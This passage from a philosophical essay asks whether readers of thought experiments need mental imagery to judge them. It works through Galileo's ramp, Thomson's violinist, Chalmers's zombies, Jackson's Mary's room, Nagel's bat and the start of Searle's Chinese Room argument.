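The last step of Galileo's reasoning gives those who think a reader need not picture the scene more support than they mention. Suppose the ball starts one metre up and the far side is a straight ramp. At a slope of ten degrees, the ball rolls about 5.8 metres along the ramp before it stops. At one degree it rolls about 57 metres, and at a tenth of a degree about 573 metres. Hardly anyone could picture the difference between a slope of a hundredth of a degree and a flat track, yet the ball eventually stops on the slope and never stops on the flat track. As with Descartes's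 thousand-sided figure, we understand a difference that we cannot picture.

Salis and Frigg also argue that imagery is not necessary. People differ a great deal in how well they form images, and they find it implausible that being bad at it would prevent someone from getting the right result. They invent a nineteenth-century physicist called Malileo, who distrusts informal reasoning. He describes the cavity as two half-parabolas, writes down the equation for the ball's motion, solves it, and works out what happens as the far side becomes flat. He reaches Galileo's conclusion, and could do so without forming any image of the ball. But Salis and Frigg only presume that people with poor imagery could follow Galileo's own version, and they acknowledge in a note that this would be an interesting empirical question.

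On their view, readers do need propositional imagination, which has three defining features. First, we are free to choose what we imagine but not what we believe. Second, we draw conclusions from what we imagine in the same way as from what we believe. If Anna is human and humans have blood in their veins, then Anna has blood in her veins, whether she is real or a character in a novel. Third, we keep what we imagine apart from what we do, so only a "hopeless country pumpkin" would climb on stage to save Desdemona from Othello.

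### Does an invitation to picture something make it necessary?

Alice Murphy suggests that an image of frictionlessness may be possible, because touch may be more relevant here than sight and perhaps we can imagine what a frictionless surface would feel like. In another passage, Galileo describes a hard, round bronze ball rolling along a very straight, smooth and polished groove. This helps readers imagine friction getting smaller, so imagery can bring us close to his idealised case. But a surface with very little friction could feel as slippery as one with none, so the reader still has to add the thought that there is no friction.

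She has two more general objections. One is that Salis and Frigg offer their view as an alternative to Norton's, but it is hard to see how the two differ. If a thought experiment consists of imagining that various things are so and then deducing consequences, it sounds like going through an argument. Their view may even be stricter than Norton's, because he allows a picture to be a premise.

Salis and Frigg add to Norton's view an account of where some of a thought experiment's unstated premises come from. They think that readers engage in a kind of make-believe, in which the text and some shared conventions determine what they are to imagine. Conan Doyle's readers, for instance, are to imagine that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, and from the map of London they can infer that he lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. Ichikawa and Jarvis give a similar account of Joe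 and the slow clock. If Murphy is right that Salis and Frigg's view collapses into Norton's, that makes it less original but doesn't make it false. A reader could still judge Galileo's case without an image.

Murphy also objects that they generalise from a single example. She thinks different thought experiments invite different kinds of imagining, depending on their purpose. Darwin, for example, asks his readers to suppose that deer have become more numerous, or other prey scarcer, at the time of year when wolves are hungriest. The swiftest and slimmest wolves would then have the best chance of surviving. Darwin wants to show that natural selection could explain a change towards such wolves. Murphy agrees that readers don't need to picture the wolf here, only to imagine that there is one, along with the deer.

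Einstein's thought experiments seem different to Murphy. In one, readers move between the viewpoints of two observers and consider what each would see. In another, they imagine chasing a beam of light, and two theories give different predictions about what they would observe. She puts Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones, in the same group. She accepts that someone could rewrite all these examples without imagery, but objects that the rewriting can leave out how scientists use them to convince people or help them understand a theory.

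Whether this counts against Salis and Frigg depends on which question we are asking. Murphy deliberately asks what authors invite readers to do instead of what readers need to do. She says that some people may be unable to form the images and that others may depend on them. Einstein plainly invites his readers to take up a viewpoint, but a reader who instead works out from the theory what each observer would see has still judged the case. So Murphy's pluralism gives good reason to doubt that all the insight is available without imagery, but less reason to doubt that readers can reach a justified verdict without it.

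### Imagining, supposing and conceiving as three different jobs

Murphy takes the idea of an invitation from Balcerak Jackson's *On the Epistemic Value of Imagining, Supposing and Conceiving* (2016). Balcerak Jackson thinks that these three activities contribute to knowledge in different ways.

For Balcerak Jackson, imagining always involves experience. *The Imagination and The Intellect* describes it as putting ourselves in the perspective of someone who is having a particular experience. To imagine a shooting star is to take up the perspective of someone who sees one, and to imagine anger is to take up that of someone who is angry. We can therefore imagine only what a person could experience. Kasaki and Miyazono (2016), in *Knowledge through Imagination*, a review of the book that contains her chapter, explain that she uses this limit to show how we can learn anything by imagining. If we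 could imagine anything at will, imagining something would be no evidence that it is possible.

Supposing requires no experience. Her example is supposing that there are finitely many prime numbers, as we do in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many. We suppose that we have a complete list of the primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that is missing from the list. If the list were 2, 3 and 5, for example, the result would be 31, which is itself a new prime. No one takes up a perspective in this proof, and there could be no such perspective anyway, because the situation is impossible.

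Murphy's example of conceiving, which involves considering what a rational thinker would accept, is David Chalmers's zombies, creatures physically just like us but with no experiences. She says she has not yet found a thought experiment in science that requires conceiving.

Balcerak Jackson's disagreement with Salis and Frigg is partly about words. They count supposing as a kind of propositional imagination, while she says that imagining is not supposing. So when they say that Galileo's readers must imagine, and she says that Euclid's readers need not, they may agree about what goes on in the readers' heads. That leaves open whether experience contributes anything when an author asks for it. She thinks Judith Thomson does ask for it in the violinist case, by inviting us to "vividly represent the scenario from the perspective of the experiencing subject".

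### Back to back with a violinist

Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, tells her story in order to test an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every person has a right to life.
2. A fetus is a person from the moment of conception.
3. A person's right to life outweighs anyone's right to decide what happens in and to their own body.
4. So nobody may end a pregnancy by killing the fetus.

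Thomson thinks the premise about conception is false, but she grants it for the sake of argument. She uses the story of the violinist to test the rest of the argument. He has a fatal kidney ailment, and only you have the right blood type to help, so the music lovers have kidnapped you and plugged his circulatory system into yours. Your kidneys now clean his blood as well as your own. You wake up back to back with him. The hospital director regrets this but points out that it will last only nine months.

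Thomson asks whether you have to stay connected to the violinist, and what you would say if it were for nine years or the rest of your life. The director could defend even that by the argument above, since violinists are persons, and persons have a right to life. She expects you to find this outrageous, which suggests that something is wrong with the argument. She argues that a right to life does not include a right to everything one needs to stay alive. If only the touch of Henry Fonda's cool hand could save her, it would be kind of him to fly in from the West Coast, but she would have no right to have him do so. The violinist has no right to use your kidneys unless you give him that right.

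Thomson writes in the second person throughout, and she clearly wants readers to put themselves in that bed. But the argument does not seem to require this. Suppose we change "you" to "a bus driver called Anna" and keep the facts about the kidnapping, the kidneys and the nine months. The director's principle still implies that Anna must stay plugged in for the rest of her life, which is very hard to believe. The argument depends on the case resembling pregnancy in the ways the principle mentions, and on it being permissible for Anna to unplug herself. A reader can check both without imagining how it feels to lie back to back with the violinist.

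Thomson insists at one point on the difference between the person affected and everyone else. She imagines that you are trapped in a tiny house with a rapidly growing child who will soon crush you to death. A bystander might reasonably refuse to choose between your life and the child's, but it does not follow that you are forbidden to defend yourself. So the verdict can depend on who is acting. That does not show that readers must imagine the action from the inside, because they can identify the person being crushed by description and apply Thomson's distinction to a stranger.

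Imagining the violinist case from the inside also favours the person attached to the violinist. You can imagine waking up with tubes in your back, but you cannot imagine being the violinist, because he is unconscious and has no experiences, although his life is at stake. A reader who relied only on imagined experience would leave him out. They could also give too much weight to details that do not matter, such as the horror of being kidnapped and tied to a stranger, which most pregnancies do not involve.

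Still, taking up the perspective may help a reader to see how great a burden the arrangement would be. The burden matters, because refusing looks much worse in a version described in the Ethics Centre's *thought experiment the famous violinist*, where you need to stay for only one hour. Balcerak Jackson's discussion of novels suggests how the perspective might help. A summary of *Crime and Punishment* can tell us, without incoherence, that a clever young man with decent options commits a terrible crime, but only the whole novel lets us understand how he could do it. If imagining the nine months gives that kind of understanding, it mainly affects how much insight a reader gains.

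The philosopher Peter Kung raises a different worry, which applies to thought experiments in ethics generally. According to Kasaki and Miyazono, he distinguishes what we imagine by means of a picture from what we add to it as background information. He thinks we can add almost anything, provided we are not certain it is false, so the added parts are no evidence that the situation is possible. In Thomson's story, a picture might show two people joined by a tube, but we have to add that unplugging would kill one of them and that nobody else has the right blood type. This is a problem for stories whose possibility is in doubt. Thomson's is strange, but nothing in it seems impossible, and we judge this from what we know of medicine, not from the picture.

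### Zombies

Kung's worry is more serious for Chalmers's zombies. *A Conceivability Argument* (Elga 1998) describes a zombie world as a physical duplicate of the actual world in which nobody has any experiences. Your zombie twin has the same brain as you, winces when it stubs its toe and says it hurts, but feels nothing. *Conceivability, Property Individuation, and Strong Necessities* sets out the argument against physicalism, in which P states all the relevant physical facts and Q states some fact about experience, such as that someone is in pain.

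1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Chalmers writes in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that the argument depends mainly on its first two premises, and that the step from conceivability to possibility is especially controversial.

Imagined sensation cannot represent what makes the zombie world different from ours, because the two worlds look the same. Imagining being a zombie does not help either. If we imagine having experiences, we are not imagining a zombie, and if we imagine no experiences, we are not imagining anything from the inside. A reader may need to have had experiences to know what zombies lack, but does not need to call any up while reading.

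Conceiving must therefore mean something else here. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of conceivability. A statement is negatively conceivable if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone, for instance because we find no contradiction in it. It is positively conceivable if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, illustrates the difference. When Chalmers discussed it in 2002, nobody had proved or refuted it, so people could rule out neither the conjecture nor its denial. Both were negatively conceivable to them, but only one could be possible, because a false mathematical statement could not have been true. Someone who pictures mathematicians announcing a counterexample has imagined only evidence that the conjecture is false, not its falsehood, since the mathematicians could be mistaken.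 Chalmers therefore thinks that failing to find a contradiction is at best weak evidence that something is possible, and that positive conceivability is a much better guide.

Chalmers holds that we can imagine a situation without forming an image of it, because we can imagine many situations that no image could represent. Some are too small to see, such as a molecule of water, and others are too large, such as Germany winning the Second World War. An invisible being that leaves no trace on anyone's senses would not appear in any image. Two scientific theories can describe different worlds that would look the same to everyone, and Chalmers thinks a conscious person and their zombie twin would arguably look the same too. In all these cases, we do more than suppose that a statement is true. We think of a particular arrangement of things and find, on reflection, that the statement is true of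 it. To imagine that Germany won the war, we might think of its armies winning certain battles and then overrunning the Allied forces in Europe.

*What is non-perceptual positive conceivability?* objects that it is hard to make sense of imagining a situation without a mental image. We understand how an image presents a situation, but without one it is unclear what is left apart from a description of the situation and the judgement that the statement is true of it. That could just be supposing with more detail. Chalmers answers that detail is not enough. For a complicated mathematical statement, we could write down any number of further statements that imply it and still have no idea of a situation in which it is true. But he admits that he has no strict definition of this kind of imagining and that we may have to take the notion as basic.

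The objection is somewhat weaker if images do not determine what we imagine either. In *Revisiting Modal Imagination*, Jensen (2014) defends Chalmers along these lines against the philosopher Alex Byrne, arguing that Byrne's account is committed to the doubtful claim that a mental image is enough to determine what someone is imagining. When we imagine a cat hidden behind a suitcase, for example, the image does not show the cat, so we have to add it in thought. If we can do that for a cat, it is not obvious why we cannot do it for larger parts of a scenario.

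A scene that is easy to picture can also hide a contradiction. Chalmers discusses a puzzle about infinitely many grim reapers. The first will kill you at one o'clock if you are still alive then, the second at half past twelve, the third at a quarter past twelve, and so on, each set for half as long after noon as the one before. You are alive just before noon, and nothing but a reaper can kill you. Each reaper is easy to picture. But you cannot be alive at any time after noon, because some reaper was due to kill you earlier. And no reaper can have killed you, because you would have had to survive all the reapers set for earlier times. So the story is incoherent, and we find this out by reasoning about the times.

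For this reason, Chalmers calls a statement ideally conceivable only if it still seems conceivable after the best possible reasoning. A good thought experiment, he says, must meet this standard, because its author leaves out most of the details and relies on the reader to judge that someone could fill them in without contradiction. The zombie scenario may not meet it. *Ideal reasoners don’t believe in zombies* (2017) argues that an ideal reasoner would not find it even negatively conceivable that all the physical facts are the same and nothing is conscious. The zombie argument would then have to use some narrower fact about experience. Choosing a suitable one would take empirical information, so reasoning alone could not establish the conclusion.

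## Must a reader of Mary's story imagine seeing red?

The zombie argument only persuades readers who accept that an exact physical copy of our world could lack experience. Frank Jackson (1982) pointed out in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* that some people sincerely deny this, and that at least one philosopher who used to accept it had come to doubt it. He wanted an argument against physicalism with premises that nearly everyone would grant, and he invented two stories about colour to supply them.

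In the less famous story, a man called Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If we shuffle them while he is blindfolded, then take the blindfold off, he sorts them into the same two groups. He sees two colours where everyone else sees only red, and to him they are as different as yellow and blue. Scientists find that his eyes separate two bands of wavelengths that ours run together. Jackson thinks we could learn every physical fact about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour and still not know what the extra colour is like. If surgeons could then give one of us Fred's visual system, people would be excited to find out. Jackson concludes that the physical facts must have left something out.

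The other story makes the same point with a familiar colour. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows, for example, which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this makes someone's lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson argues that a black-and-white television must be enough for learning all this. Then Mary leaves the room, or someone gives her a colour television. Jackson finds it "just obvious" that she will learn something about the world and about what people experience when they look at it. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that there is more to know than physical information.

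Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, extended her knowledge to everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, along with the causes and effects of every brain state. He also set out the argument in three lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, there is something about other people that she does not know, because she learns it when she gets out.
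3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

The argument concerns other people because a physicalist can agree that Mary learns about herself. Before her release she had never experienced red, so there were no facts about her experience of it for her to know. But other people were experiencing red the whole time she was studying them. When she sees her first ripe tomato, Jackson says, she will realise that their experiences had a feature that was obvious to them but hidden from her.

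### Mary's imagination and the reader's

The philosopher Paul Churchland took Jackson to be claiming that Mary could not imagine what seeing red is like. Jackson replied that "powers of imagination are not to the point", because his claim was that she would not know what it is like. If physicalism were true, he argued, she would already know and would not need imagination, which people fall back on when they lack knowledge.

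A person can imagine something accurately without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never seen a picture of their great-grandmother might happen to imagine her face exactly and still not know what she looked like. Similarly, Mary might form an image that happened to match what other people experience when they look at tomatoes, without having any idea that it did.

But Jackson's remark is about what Mary can imagine, while the reader has to decide whether the second line is true. The reader might do so by calling up an image of red, thinking of a page of neurophysiology and noticing that nothing on the page resembles the image. They might also imagine being Mary as she steps out of the room and sees the tomato.

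Imagining being Mary and comparing the sight of red with a page of scientific facts both help less than they seem to. A reader already knows what red looks like, so imagining a grey room cannot recreate Mary's ignorance, and the surprise they imagine for her when she leaves is one they have decided to give her. The comparison is useful only if the page they have in mind contains everything that physics, chemistry and neurophysiology will ever discover.

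### Can anyone imagine knowing everything physical?

Some doubts about the story's coherence are practical. A black-and-white room might not stop Mary from having colour experiences, and after so many years there she might be unable to see colour at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* suggests changing the story so that Mary sees only in black and white from birth until a medical procedure gives her normal vision. The first half of that version has happened to a real person, the psychologist Knut Nordby, who specialised in colour vision and saw no colour.

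Daniel Dennett's more serious complaint is that hardly any reader follows the instructions. Nobody can imagine knowing every physical fact, because it is so far beyond anything we are used to. Readers instead imagine someone who knows a great deal, perhaps everything that scientists know today, and of course that person would learn something from seeing red. Dennett compares this to imagining that Mary is extremely rich in order to work out what would happen if she owned everything, which would miss the fact that she would have nothing left to buy.

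Dennett offers a different ending to the story. Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She notices the trick at once. She had already worked out exactly what effect a blue or a yellow object would have on her nervous system, including which thoughts it would cause, so the experience doesn't surprise her. Dennett thinks the usual ending doesn't prove that Mary learns something, though he doesn't think his own ending proves that she learns nothing.

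Many philosophers doubt that Mary could spot the trick. A better reply, which the Stanford entry also gives, is that Jackson can accept that she would. If Mary sees the banana and concludes that this must be what people call blue, she forms new beliefs about experiences of this kind, such as that a clear sky produces them, so her earlier knowledge was incomplete. In the version of the trick in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Mary scans her own brain and sees that it is in the state that other people's brains are in when they see blue. She has the experience first and looks up its name afterwards, which is no evidence that she already knew what blue looked like.

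Dennett would say that his Mary needs no scanner, because she had predicted all her own reactions. But he and Jackson disagree about whether someone who can predict every reaction to blue thereby knows what blue is like.

In *What RoboMary Knows*, Dennett replaces Mary with a robot that has black-and-white cameras for eyes but is otherwise equipped for colour vision. RoboMary works out what state she would be in if she saw a ripe tomato through colour cameras, then puts herself into that state. The paper also has a human version, in which Mary daydreams for hours, happens to imagine red, and checks the result against everything she knows.

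Both of them seem to end up knowing what red is like without seeing anything red. Jackson can accept that, and he later wrote that a false memory of seeing red would do just as well as a real one. But each of them had to get into a special state, by engineering or by luck, whereas Jackson says in the 1982 paper that if physicalism were true, enough physical information would make any feat of imagination unnecessary. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) instead traces the disagreement to Dennett's claim that no fact settles what a subjective experience consists in. A reader who accepts that claim will not think Mary has anything left to find out.

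Daniel Stoljar argues more modestly that Mary has all the relevant physical facts and we don't, so we may be missing the ones that would let her deduce what red is like. McClelland turns this into a dilemma for Jackson. If there are good reasons to think that a finished science would not imply anything about what red is like, those reasons refute physicalism without Mary's help. If there are no such reasons, we should not trust the verdict that she learns something when she sees red.

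If you tell me enough about the forces between water molecules and what happens as they speed up, I can work out that the water will boil. Jackson says in *Mind and Illusion* that deducing what it is like to see red from physical information "seems a totally different matter". This is a reason for the verdict, and a reader can appreciate it without picturing red or boiling water. It is not conclusive, because we understand boiling much better than we understand vision. But I cannot see that an image of red would make it any stronger, since the reader judging Mary's case lacks a finished neuroscience, which an image would not supply.

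### Does Mary learn a fact?

The three-line argument is valid as long as "know" means the same thing in both premises. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis think it does not. On their view, Mary leaves the room with new abilities but no new facts. Nemirow holds that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine having it, and Lewis adds the abilities to remember and recognise it. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains something important without learning any fact missing from the manual. If Mary's gain is like that, she could have known every fact about other people while still in her room.

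Jackson replies by continuing the story. While she was in the room, Mary attended a lecture on scepticism about other minds. When she sees the tomato, she thinks that she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from a single case, her own. In the end she decides that she does know. Her abilities have not changed while she wavers, so she cannot have been wondering about them. Jackson concludes that she was wondering whether she had learned a fact about other people.

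This is a good argument that Mary has a factual question to worry about, but it is less clear that the answer is a new fact. Mary knew in her room that her brain works like other people's, so a physicalist can say that her worry is about something she already knew, described in different terms. Jackson admits that he has no proof that she gains factual knowledge, and claims only that his premises are highly plausible.

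According to the Stanford entry, most physicalists who reply to the argument hold that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The entry gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice. John knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say that he learns no new fact. If Mary is like John, the second line of Jackson's argument can be true in one sense while the conclusion is false. The difficulty for physicalists is to explain what her new way of thinking about red consists in without appealing to anything non-physical.

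A vivid image of red would not help a reader choose between these accounts. Jackson, Lewis and Nemirow could all picture the same tomato and still disagree about whether Mary had learned a fact or gained an ability.

### Could Mary already imagine red?

Amy Kind gives a different argument against the ability reply. In *Mary's Powers of Imagination*, she argues that Mary can imagine seeing red while she is still in her room, so she cannot gain that ability by leaving. People imagine ghosts, time machines and light sabres without having come across any. To the objection that Mary would only be imagining some shade of grey, Kind replies that Mary can imagine seeing red and get it wrong. In the same way, a pregnant woman whose baby turns out to have more hair than she imagined was still imagining her own baby.

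Defenders of the ability reply could say that Mary gains the ability to imagine red correctly. Kind finds it hard to say what "correctly" means. D. H. Mellor suggests that people imagine an experience correctly if they would recognise it when they had it, so someone who imagines sugar tasting like salt does not know what sugar tastes like. But some people who go blind late in life say they can still imagine red, although they can no longer recognise it. Bence Nanay suggests that Mary gains the ability to tell the experience of red apart from others, whether she is having it or imagining it. Kind objects that this is an ability to discriminate, and that imagination plays no real part in it.

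Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, also doubts that any standard would exclude Mary without excluding too much. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, designs equipment for cattle by imagining what a cow would see and hear, and her success suggests that she gets at least some of it right. A standard loose enough to include Grandin may include Mary as well. Churchland points out that trained musicians can imagine a chord they have never heard if someone tells them the notes. If experiences of colour also have parts that we have not noticed, Mary might be able to build up red in the same way. Kind admits that this argument has many ifs, and that Mary's case may turn out to be an exception to what imagination can do.

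Kind's objection is a bigger problem for Nemirow, who relies on imagination alone, than for Lewis, who can still say that Mary gains the ability to recognise red. It also affects what it means to ask readers to imagine seeing red. If they may get it wrong, anyone can do it, including someone who has never seen a colour. If they have to get it right, readers who have never seen red or anything much like it presumably can't do it, and we need to know whether those readers could still judge the story.

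### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he explains that we know what it is like to see red because seeing red affects us and leaves a memory trace, and that as far as we know these causes are all physical. He thinks we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best account of their causes requires. Since a purely physical process takes Mary from not knowing what red is like to knowing it, we should not suppose that what she learns goes beyond the physical facts.

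This is a reason to think the argument goes wrong, but it does not identify the mistake. Jackson does that in *Mind and Illusion*, using the view that an experience of red represents things as being a certain way. On this view, the striking redness belongs to how the experience represents the tomato and is not a property of the experience itself, just as a belief in fairies does not contain any fairies. So there is no extra property of other people's experiences for Mary to discover. She enters a new kind of state, and knowing what that state is like is being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. Jackson ends up agreeing with Lewis and Nemirow, though he says he cannot see how anyone could have known they were right without this view of experience.

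He also tries to explain why the old verdict is so attractive. We have to collect a lot of information to find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, but colour vision gives us equally complicated information about our surroundings in a single glance. We therefore take that information to be about something simple, and since no simple physical property fits, we think it must be about something non-physical.

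Jackson still feels the pull of his original verdict, which he calls a hangover from a confusion. He changed his mind because of a theory about where our opinions come from and what experiences are, and nothing suggests that he pictured Mary's tomato any differently afterwards.

### When the reader has not had the experience either

A reader who agrees that Mary learns something might be relying on a present image of red, on having seen red in the past, or on a general belief that descriptions do not convey what experiences are like. Most readers have all three, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Several stories in the sources involve a sensation that the reader lacks.

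In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who can perceive the microscopic structure of atoms. The archangel knows ammonia's structure and can predict what it will do to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but according to Broad, he could not predict what it smells like "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Readers who have never smelled ammonia can follow this as easily as those who have, and have the same reason to agree or disagree with Broad.

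Thomas Nagel's bat example goes further than Mary's story, because no human reader has had a bat's experience of finding its way by the echoes of its own cries. Nagel says that imagining himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day would tell him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. He wants to know what it is like for the bat. If readers had to imagine the bat's sensation to judge the case, nobody could agree with Nagel that we do not know what it is like.

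Fred's extra colour is the closest match to Mary's red. We have never seen it and cannot picture it, but the claim that the physical facts would not tell us what it is like seems about as plausible as the same claim about Mary's red. So readers do not need to have had the missing sensation or be able to picture it. The general belief appears to be enough. If so, someone blind from birth could judge Mary's case much as the rest of us judge Fred's.

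That belief most likely comes from experience of some kind. Most people have tasted a new food and found that reading the menu had not prepared them for it. Jackson also helps his readers by comparing Fred's two colours with yellow and blue, which they have seen. These stories therefore leave open whether a being with no experience at all could understand what Mary lacks, but no human reader is in that position.

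The archangel and the bat also have weaknesses that Mary's story avoids. The Internet Encyclopedia entry points out that a physicalist can simply deny that the archangel would be ignorant of the smell, and the discussion then stalls. Someone who says that Mary already knows what red is like before she leaves her room has to explain why she seems to find out when she leaves. Her release gives the story this advantage, and a reader can see why it matters without imagining the colour of the tomato. A physicalist can reply to the bat example that human imagination is limited. Jackson makes this reply himself in the 1982 paper, since physicalists make no special claims about what human beings can imagine. Nagel concludes only that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, which is more cautious than Jackson's conclusion.

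If the verdict on Mary rests on a general belief about descriptions, however, it may prove less than Jackson wanted. Churchland imagines that Mary also hears black-and-white lectures from a dualist, who tells her all about non-physical qualities. She would still seem to learn something on her release, so the argument would refute dualism as well. Jackson answers that lectures could tell her everything in the physicalist's account but not everything about the qualities of experience. That answer is fair if lectures can convey every physical fact in full. But some physicalists say that a fact can be physical even if nobody can learn it from a lecture.

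An image of red would not be enough for what Mary learns either. Martine Nida-Rümelin describes a woman called Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room to one with abstract paintings and coloured furniture but nothing to show which colours things outside have. She can now recognise red and blue when she sees them. But if asked which of four coloured slides matches the way a clear sky looks to other people, she might choose the red one. She has the sensations but still lacks the knowledge about other people that Jackson's argument concerns. By contrast, a reader without colour vision could judge that Mary learns something, but would not know what she learns.

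### Four people in five

In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) presented a version of the story to members of the general US population. Of the respondents, 82.1 per cent said that Mary has to see red before she knows what seeing it is like. This share was significantly above chance, and the answer was common in every demographic group.

The result is good evidence that most people, not just philosophers, accept Jackson's premise. It doesn't show how they reached that verdict, because the share could have been the same whether every respondent had pictured a red tomato or none had. To test whether imagery matters, researchers would have to compare the verdicts of people who form mental images with those of people who do not, and check that both groups understood the story.

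The majority could also be wrong. If Dennett is right that readers imagine Mary knowing a great deal rather than every physical fact, most respondents probably did so too. And the survey doesn't settle Jackson's dispute with Lewis and Nemirow, because all three think that Mary does not know what it is like to see red until she sees it.

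## Must a reader of the Chinese Room imagine being inside it?

Frank Jackson thought that powers of imagination were beside the point in Mary's story, but John Searle made imagining part of his method. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) wrote that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask "what it would be like if my mind actually worked" the way the theory describes. He then told a story about himself in a room and reported what he would and would not understand there. Of the well-known thought experiments, the Chinese Room should therefore be the most likely to require imagining from the inside.

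In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, the right answer is no, though the story never mentions eating. The programs could answer such questions correctly because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants, much as Gettier's readers know what usually happens when people apply for jobs. Some people concluded that a computer running such a program literally understands the story. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

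Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first purely by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, about which shapes to hand back in response to which. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the rules a program, but he knows none of this. In time, nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

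The same people also give Searle stories in English, and he answers questions about them in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers are equally good. But he finds it "quite obvious" that he does not understand a word of the Chinese stories. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand them either.

### The argument in three lines

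A bare version of the argument, adapted slightly from Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, runs as follows:

1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program and not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument is valid, and like Gettier's it needs only one possible case. The premise about Searle combines the claim that a person could run such a program, which is a question of coherence, with the verdict that he would not understand Chinese. The other premise depends on the assumption that any understanding produced by running the program belongs to whoever carries out the steps.

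A reader doesn't have to imagine being Searle to conclude that he wouldn't understand Chinese in the room. He later retold the story in the third person, about a native English speaker who knows no Chinese, and that version is just as convincing. Nobody tells this man what any of the symbols mean. If someone passes him a note in Chinese warning that the building is on fire, he will look up the shapes, hand back a suitable reply and stay at his desk. If someone then asks him in English what the note said, he won't be able to answer. These are good reasons to think he doesn't understand Chinese, and a reader can appreciate them without picturing the room.

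Some readers would also find it hard to imagine being inside the room. Searle claimed in Scientific American (1990) that "any person can try for himself or herself" his refutation of strong AI, starting from a language they do not understand. Someone who reads Chinese fluently can't easily see the characters as squiggles, just as someone who has seen red can't easily recreate Mary's ignorance. Readers of Chinese can substitute a language they don't know, or simply accept that Searle doesn't know Chinese.

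### Does the argument need the room?

Searle later gave an argument that leaves out the room altogether. Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, while semantics concerns what they mean. The version from 1984, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, runs roughly like this:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they consist only of syntax.
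2. Minds have contents, which means that they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

A logician can illustrate the premise about syntax with a rule that anyone who has written "A # B" may also write "A". A student can follow this rule perfectly without the symbols meaning anything. The symbols get a meaning only when someone decides, for instance, that "#" stands for "and".

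If this argument works, readers don't need the story to reach the conclusion. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, writes that it "follows immediately" from the nature of programs and minds. But Hauser argues that the logician's example shows only that some formal things have no meaning, so programs might still be formal things that do. Similarly, sparrows are animals, and being an animal is not enough to be able to fly, but it doesn't follow that being a sparrow is not enough.

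Searle could close the gap by claiming that nothing formal is ever enough for meaning. Hauser accepts that the argument is then valid, but thinks its first premise becomes false. The candidates for minds are running programs, not programs stored on a disk, and a running program is a physical process with causes and effects as well as a form. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody, which argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake.

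The story avoids this parody because Searle runs the program in his room and doesn't just read it. He is like someone who has followed the recipe, and he still seems not to understand Chinese. So the story does contribute to the argument. But once we accept that someone can run any program without understanding, we no longer need the general premise about syntax, because the conclusion follows from the story and the fact that minds have contents.

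Searle doesn't always present the Chinese Room as something to imagine from the inside. When critics accused him of relying on an intuition, he replied in 1988 that the story only reminds us of the conceptual truth that manipulating symbols is different from understanding them. Hauser complains that Searle uses the story to support his premise about syntax when someone doubts the premise, and the premise to support the story when someone doubts the story. "Each takes in the other's laundry", he writes. This seems fair, because a reader who doubts that any program could be enough for understanding will accept both, while one who thinks the right program would be enough has been given no independent reason to accept either.

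### Is anyone else in the room?

According to the most common objection, the systems reply, Searle does not understand Chinese, but the whole system that runs the program does. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle answers by changing the story so that he memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. "There isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that the system doesn't either.

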